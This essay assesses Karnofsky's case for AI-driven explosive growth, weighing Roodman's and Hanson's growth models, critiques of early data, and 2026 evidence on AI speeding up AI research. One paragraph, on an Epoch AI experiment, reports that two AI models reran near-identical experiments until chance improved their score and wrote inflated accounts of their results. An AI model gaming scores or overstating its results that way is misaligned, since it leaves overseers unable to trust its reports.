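Karnofsky replies that AI wouldn't have to automate the whole economy. It might be enough for AI to develop ever better computers, solar panels, mining and manufacturing robots, and space probes that build more computers where energy and metal are abundant. He admits that he hasn't shown in detail how this would avoid bottlenecks. There would be less to automate, but those industries also involve slow experiments. And if they grew rapidly while the rest of the economy didn't, Jones's point about falling prices would apply to them, and measured world output might not explode. Energy use and computing power still could, which would be enough for many of the consequences Karnofsky cares about.

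Erdil and Besiroglu go through nine objections, including regulation, shortages of land and energy, slow automation and AI too unreliable to use unsupervised. They judge each one "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to block explosive growth. On regulation, they point to England's attempt to keep its industrial technology at home by banning the export of machinery and the emigration of skilled workers. Smugglers defeated the bans, and England had repealed them by the 1840s. But several unlikely obstacles can add up to a likely one, and Erdil and Besiroglu end at about even odds of explosive growth this century if human-level AI arrives this century. (Their introduction gives even odds without that condition, which is a much stronger claim.)

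The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, expects the figure of 0.32, which was estimated from human research, to drift towards zero as AI researchers multiply. If it fell to 0.1, α would have to exceed 0.9 for growth to accelerate. The foundation still predicts a temporary speed-up that could be "quite dramatic" but would never sustain 30% growth. This is close to Jones's position, and much of the disagreement is about how long very fast growth could last.

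### How much research AI does now

In 2021 nobody could test the premise that AI might do research, but there is now some evidence, most of it about AI research itself. Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* (2026) reported in September that Anthropic's model Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development. Anthropic put the share at under 1% in February. Anthropic relied on ratings by its own models, and people still supervised the work.

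METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, gives a more independent estimate in its 11-week investigation, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Lorica's summary in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice the earlier pace, and METR tentatively attributes 80% of the current speed-up to AI. The estimated speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis, and falls to 1.4 times if it includes other companies' models. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the conclusion properly.

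These figures also give a rough measure of the bottlenecks. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out how much faster researchers must be working if AI has doubled overall progress:

1. Progress comes from better algorithms and from more computing power for training. If only the algorithms are speeding up, they have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast.
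2. Finding better algorithms takes experiments as well as labor. If the two matter equally, the speed-up in labor has to be the square of that, or about four to nine times.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, which raises the figure to perhaps ten.

Cotra calls this very uncertain, though Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times. If she is right, a tenfold increase in research labor has only doubled the rate of progress. AI would have to keep adding labor just to maintain that rate, but if it does, she thinks the gains could compound very quickly.

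Tests of whether AI can do research on its own have gone worse. In an experiment described in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), the research group Epoch AI gave Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 hours each of computing on specialised chips and asked them to invent a training method. Epoch AI compared the results with a method that human researchers had recently published and neither model had seen. Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain after an adjustment for its slower training, and Fable 5 achieved nothing useful. Both models reran nearly identical experiments until chance produced a better score, and their write-ups made the results look better than they were. Two newer models that seemed to remember the published method also fell short of it, so carrying out ideas is a bottleneck as well as coming up with them.

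The two sets of results are compatible because AI can make researchers much faster when they choose the problems and check the answers, yet still fail when it has to do everything itself. But as long as each project needs a person to check it, the supply of people limits how much research extra AI can add. The Duplicator was supposed to remove that limit. Owen and Bye expect the gap to narrow, since recent models score far better than those of a year earlier would have. Even a fully automated AI laboratory would close only part of Karnofsky's loop, because better AI would still have to raise output across the rest of the economy.

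## Whether history shows steady acceleration, and how much the argument needs it

The feedback loop behind the Duplicator is more plausible if something like it has already run for thousands of years. Karnofsky thinks it ran until the demographic transition. But the figures for population and output are less reliable the further back they go, and researchers disagree about whether growth sped up gradually or in a few jumps.

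### Fitting one curve to 12,000 years

Karnofsky's main source for gradual acceleration is David Roodman's *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), written for Open Philanthropy. It uses gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year, from 10,000 BCE to 2019. In 1990 dollars, the series goes from $1.6 billion to $73.6 trillion. The starting figure is 4 million people times $400 each, an estimate of bare subsistence.

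Roodman plots output against the number of years left until 2047, both on logarithmic scales, and the points fall close to a straight line, which is the pattern of hyperbolic growth, dy/dt = ay^(1+b), where y is output. Calculated from the output he gives for several dates on the line, b is about 0.56. Each time the economy doubles, its percentage growth rate rises by about 47%, so the next doubling takes about 68% as long as the last.

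A smooth curve can't represent events like the fall of Rome or the Black Death, so Roodman adds random shocks. A shock has lasting effects because later growth depends on the size of the economy after it. He fits this model to the whole series and runs it thousands of times from 10,000 BCE. In a sample of twenty runs, one reaches infinite output by 3000 BCE, while others still haven't by 5000 CE. Real history mostly stays between the 40th and 60th percentiles of the runs.

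Output almost always becomes infinite in Roodman's model, even with the randomness he hoped would make this avoidable. Starting from 2019, the model gives a 1 in 10^69 chance that output never becomes infinite, and a median date of 2047 for when it does. His 95% range for that median is 2031 to 2063, and individual runs can fall outside it. Karnofsky cites explosive growth by 2043 to 2065, a somewhat later and narrower range.

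The equation has some basis in economic theory. Robert Solow's standard growth model assumes that technology improves at a fixed rate whatever the economy does, which builds in steady growth. Roodman lets people invest output in technology too. Suppose in one generation they double labor, capital, skills and technology. Output quadruples, because twice as much labor, capital and skill is used twice as productively. With four times as much to reinvest, the next generation can triple all four, and output rises ninefold.

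Roodman doesn't expect infinite output, because new inventions take time to spread, though growth could still be enormous. When he adds natural resources that the economy uses up to his model, the explosive growth turns into a collapse. He takes the model's infinities as a sign that the human economy is unstable and could either grow explosively or collapse.

Roodman's model does worst on the industrial revolution. When he fitted it to the data up to 1700 and simulated growth to 1820, actual output in 1820 was at the 95th percentile of the simulations. Output was also above the 90th percentile when he repeated the test for 1870 and 1913, using all the data before each date. Since 1990, output has been unusually low compared with the simulations. If the model were right, the results of his 14 tests would be spread evenly across the percentiles, and there would be only about a 1% chance of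 three in a row above the 90th. He concludes that 19th-century growth broke with the past. A footnote in Karnofsky's burden-of-proof post quotes Roodman's advice to read the projection loosely, as "merely adding plausibility to an upswing in the next century".

### How much anyone knows about early growth

Until about 1800 most people lived close to subsistence, so Roodman's early output figures are largely population figures multiplied by a constant. Many of the population figures come from a historical atlas by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, who jokingly admitted that they had occasionally "pulled numbers out of the sky."

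In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer claimed that the growth rate rose in proportion to the size of the economy from the start of farming until the 20th century. Ben Garfinkel examines this claim in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020) and thinks the data are too weak to support it. As far as he can tell, Kremer's estimates for 10,000 BCE to 400 BCE go back to one speculative paragraph in a much older book. Garfinkel also looked at archaeological data that he believes economists had not analysed before. The best-grounded datasets were, if anything, weak evidence against the claim.

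Garfinkel accepts that growth rose in the centuries around the industrial revolution, but he finds almost no evidence that this continued an older trend. A single transition fits the data at least as well. He also finds that Kremer's model may stop predicting hyperbolic growth if one of its key parameters is estimated from more recent data. Garfinkel argues against the case where b equals 1, whereas Roodman's fit has a weaker feedback, so the data could count against Kremer's version without ruling out Roodman's. Both versions rely on early figures that are unreliable.

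A commenter who had reviewed an earlier draft agreed about the data for the years 1 to 1500, noting that an error of a factor of 1.5 in the population of year 1 would matter a great deal. Over 1,500 years, that error changes the annual growth rate by 0.027 percentage points. A population that doubles every 1,000 years grows by 0.07% a year, so the error could account for a large part of any apparent acceleration.

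But the commenter didn't think this favoured separate jumps. Without those figures, people have to rely on what they already found plausible, and continuous acceleration is the simpler model. A series of three exponential periods ought to fit better because it has more parameters to adjust, yet the commenter thought it fitted the data after 1500 terribly. The main reason to consider the three-period model is the traditional picture of an agricultural and an industrial revolution, which also depends partly on guesswork. Another commenter still preferred jumps because there are concrete stories about their causes. Someone replied that with enough such stories, growth starts to look continuous again.

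The two pictures can also be hard to tell apart. Suppose people get some food by gathering, which hardly grows, and some by farming, which grows steadily. Total growth stays low while farming is small, then rises quickly once farming provides most of the food. The first commenter applied the same reasoning to AI. If an automated part of the economy doubles every year or two, it adds about five percentage points to growth when it reaches a tenth of the economy, and about ten points a year or two later. This would look like a jump on a graph covering thousands of years.

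In *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, Yakovenko (2025) fits a model to population history that shows both gradual acceleration and a sudden jump. Population grew roughly exponentially from 10,000 BCE to 3000 BCE, then at a rising percentage rate until about 1700. In his formula for this period, part of the growth rate is fixed and part rises with population. The formula's growth rate increases from about 0.04% a year at the start to 0.09% by 1693, when he switches to a second set of parameters that gives about 0.39% at the same population. He attributes the change to the industrial revolution and fossil fuels.

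The new curve follows the hyperbolic pattern that von Foerster found in 1960 from 1700 to 2000, and it has a singularity in 2030. Population has been below this curve since 2000, so Yakovenko replaces the singularity with a peak of 8.23 billion people in the same year. The slowdown appears in the data, but the 2030 peak comes from his formula, which he chose so that population would stop rising in that year.

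His work supports some acceleration before 1700, though it depends on the same kind of historical estimates that Garfinkel distrusts. It doesn't show that economic acceleration is over, because since the late 19th century output has been able to grow much faster than population.

### If growth came in jumps

In *A note on historical economic growth*, Karnofsky's best guess is that the record is a "reasonable (though ambiguous)" fit with continuous acceleration, but he is far from confident. If better data ruled out continuous acceleration, Roodman's projection would fail and need to be replaced. The main alternative is a series of growth modes: a very slow one before farming, a faster one for about 10,000 years, and the much faster industrial one of the last 200 years. If the economy has moved to a faster mode before, it could do so again.

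He turns to Robin Hanson's *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998, revised 2000) for a projection of this kind. Hanson fits three exponential modes to 54 estimates of world output going back two million years, and assumes the next change will speed up growth by about as much as an earlier one did. He adds the growth of animal brains before humans as an extra example, although he says it isn't directly comparable because brain size isn't output.

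The fourth column below gives Hanson's results. He estimated that the industrial economy would eventually double every 6.3 years. At the 3.2% growth now forecast for 2026, it would double about every 22 years, so the last column repeats the calculation using that figure.

| Past change | Doubling time before and after | Speed-up | Next doubling time, from 6.3 years | Next doubling time, from 22 years |
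|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain growth to hunting | 34 million to 224,000 years | about 150 times | 2.1 weeks | 8 weeks |
| Hunting to farming | 224,000 to 909 years | about 250 times | 1.3 weeks | 5 weeks |
| Farming to industry | 909 to 6.3 years (or 22) | about 140 times (or 41) | 2.3 weeks | 28 weeks |

Hanson called this "a remarkably precise estimate of an amazingly fast growth rate". The precision is misleading, since it comes from three numbers, only two of which concern an economy. He also fitted a model with four modes, which splits the industrial period in two. It fit the data almost as well as the version he preferred, with an average error of 1.8% against 1.7%, but its forecasts for the next doubling time ranged from 0.05 to 4 years. The two models' forecasts differ by a factor of up to about 160.

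Growth since then has also been slower than his preferred model implies. In that model, the industrial mode overtakes the old one in 2020. The formula gives growth of nearly 6% and rising in 2026, about twice the actual rate.

Hanson's dates are even less certain. If the industrial mode had lasted for as many doublings of output as farming or hunting, the next mode would have begun in 1976 or 1996. The brain-growth comparison gives 2072, and counting the doublings another way gives 2067, 2075 or 2120. When Hanson tested his preferred model on data up to 1900, it gave a date of about 2060 for the takeover by industry, instead of 2020, and he concluded that it was better at estimating growth rates than timing.

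Hanson also describes a "slow" mode in which the economy doubles every two years, or grows by 41% a year. Twenty doublings would take 40 years and make the economy a million times larger. In a later post, *Testing My Growth Model*, he expects the economy to start doubling every month or faster within a century or so, though he admits that the data on the earliest eras are "pretty poor".

If there is another jump like the last two, growth would almost certainly become explosive, even on the slower figures in the table. But two past jumps provide very little evidence about whether or when there will be a third. Karnofsky agrees that there are no strong reasons to expect the modes to follow a pattern, and says Hanson's projection is a best guess at what happens if they do. He thinks his conclusions would still hold without continuous acceleration, though the arguments for them would be somewhat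 weaker. That seems right for the claim that growth could explode, since his theoretical case doesn't depend on the historical data. The claim that the trend points to this century would be weakened much more, because the dates from Hanson's two models range from 1963 to 2162.

### The recent plateau

Karnofsky says the world economy has grown by a few percent a year for more than 200 years, and he calls growth over that time "remarkably stable". Roodman's figures show a different pattern. The right-hand column below shows what his fitted curve implies for the same periods.

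| Period | Actual growth per year | Growth on Roodman's curve |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 BCE to 1820 | 0.05% | 0.06% |
| 1820 to 2000 | 2.2% | 1.6% |
| 2000 to 2019 | 3.7% | 5.0% |
| 2026 (forecast) | 3.2% | 8.7% |

World growth was faster after 2000 than its average over the previous 180 years, so it can't have been constant since 1820. Hanson's four-mode fit puts a large part of the increase early in the 20th century, when the dominant doubling time fell from 58 years to 15. Davidson also finds that growth in both total world output and income per person in the leading economies has risen significantly over the past 300 years. Only the per-person growth rate in those economies has been steady since 1900, at about 2% a year.

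World output could keep accelerating after 1900 partly because population growth was still rising. According to Roodman, population growth peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and has since halved. Poorer countries such as China have also been catching up. Countries that can copy existing technology can grow faster than those that have to invent it, but only until they close the gap.

The plateau is therefore shorter than Karnofsky suggests, which makes it easier to see as a pause. Roodman notes that earlier slowdowns each ended in a burst of innovation. But the correction also weakens Karnofsky's evidence, because catch-up growth doesn't show that a larger economy finds new ideas faster. In the leading economies, where most new technology has to come from, growth in income per person hasn't sped up for over a century, even though the world economy has become many times larger.

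The latest official forecasts show no sign of a return to accelerating growth. On 4 December 2026 the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, forecast world growth of 3.2% for 2026 and 3.3% for each of the next two years, according to Xinhua's *Global economic growth projected at 3.2 pct in 2026* (2026). The International Monetary Fund's October forecast for 2026 was 3.1%. Its figures, reported by Hou Xintong (2026) for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, also show poorer countries catching up, with growth of 3.7% for emerging and developing economies and 2.1% for advanced ones.

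These forecasts do take AI into account. The OECD says that investment in AI has raised growth, and that wider use could add 0.2 to 0.6 percentage points a year to productivity growth. Even an extra 0.6 points would leave world growth below 4%. But fewer than 10% of people use AI every day, and most firms that have adopted it haven't reorganised their work around it, so the figures are weak evidence of what full automation would do.

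### What Karnofsky uses the history for

In the burden-of-proof post, Karnofsky uses the growth record to answer an objection. AI that could automate science might make the economy grow by 100% a year or more, and the objection is that the world doesn't change that fast. If such AI were close, growth should already be speeding up, but in the most developed economies it has been stagnating. He calls this objection reasonable and says it makes him especially sceptical of forecasts that put transformative AI in 2036 or earlier.

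Karnofsky replies that growth looks steady only over the last couple of centuries. Over thousands of years it has mostly accelerated, so the recent stability could be a "blip" that ends when technology restores the feedback loop. In *Holden Karnofsky on the most important century*, he told 80,000 Hours that people seem to be living on "this rocket ship that took off five seconds ago".

Karnofsky doesn't need Roodman's curve to be right for this purpose. If growth has changed enormously before, whether gradually or in jumps, then its recent stability can't rule out another change. Garfinkel's criticisms mostly don't affect this reply, because he too accepts that growth rose around the industrial revolution. But the reply shows only that explosive growth isn't absurd, without giving its probability. Karnofsky says he offers Roodman's dates more as a perspective on the burden of proof than as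 a "mainline forecast" of when the AI will arrive.

Karnofsky gave the trend a larger role in 2022, in an email that the economist Tyler Cowen published on the blog Marginal Revolution as *Holden Karnofsky emails me on transformative AI*. He lists his reasons for expecting transformative AI this century. He cites the biological anchors, expert surveys and the forecasting site Metaculus, and says that the "most naive extrapolations" of economic growth imply a singularity, or at least a new growth mode. He separately mentions the analyses that are "basically about rebutting" a high burden of proof. He doesn't see how anyone could put the probability below about one third, and his own estimate in 2021 was higher.

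The email is a short summary, and "most naive" is a clear warning, but he still counts the growth trend as a reason to expect AI this century. In the 2021 post, he had used the trend mainly to show that such AI shouldn't seem too strange to consider. He returned to the series in August 2025 on Spencer Greenberg's podcast Clearer Thinking. The episode's listed topics include whether the last century's growth can continue and whether swarms of AI systems can speed up research.

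The 2021 use is easier to defend. Roodman's curve reaches infinity around 2047 because in his model growth keeps speeding up as the economy gets larger, but according to Karnofsky, the feedback behind that broke down in the 19th century. If AI restores that feedback, the date of the explosion depends on when somebody builds the AI, which we can't predict from output figures for the Middle Ages. The rough agreement between Roodman's dates and Karnofsky's 50% chance by 2060 is therefore weak support for either.
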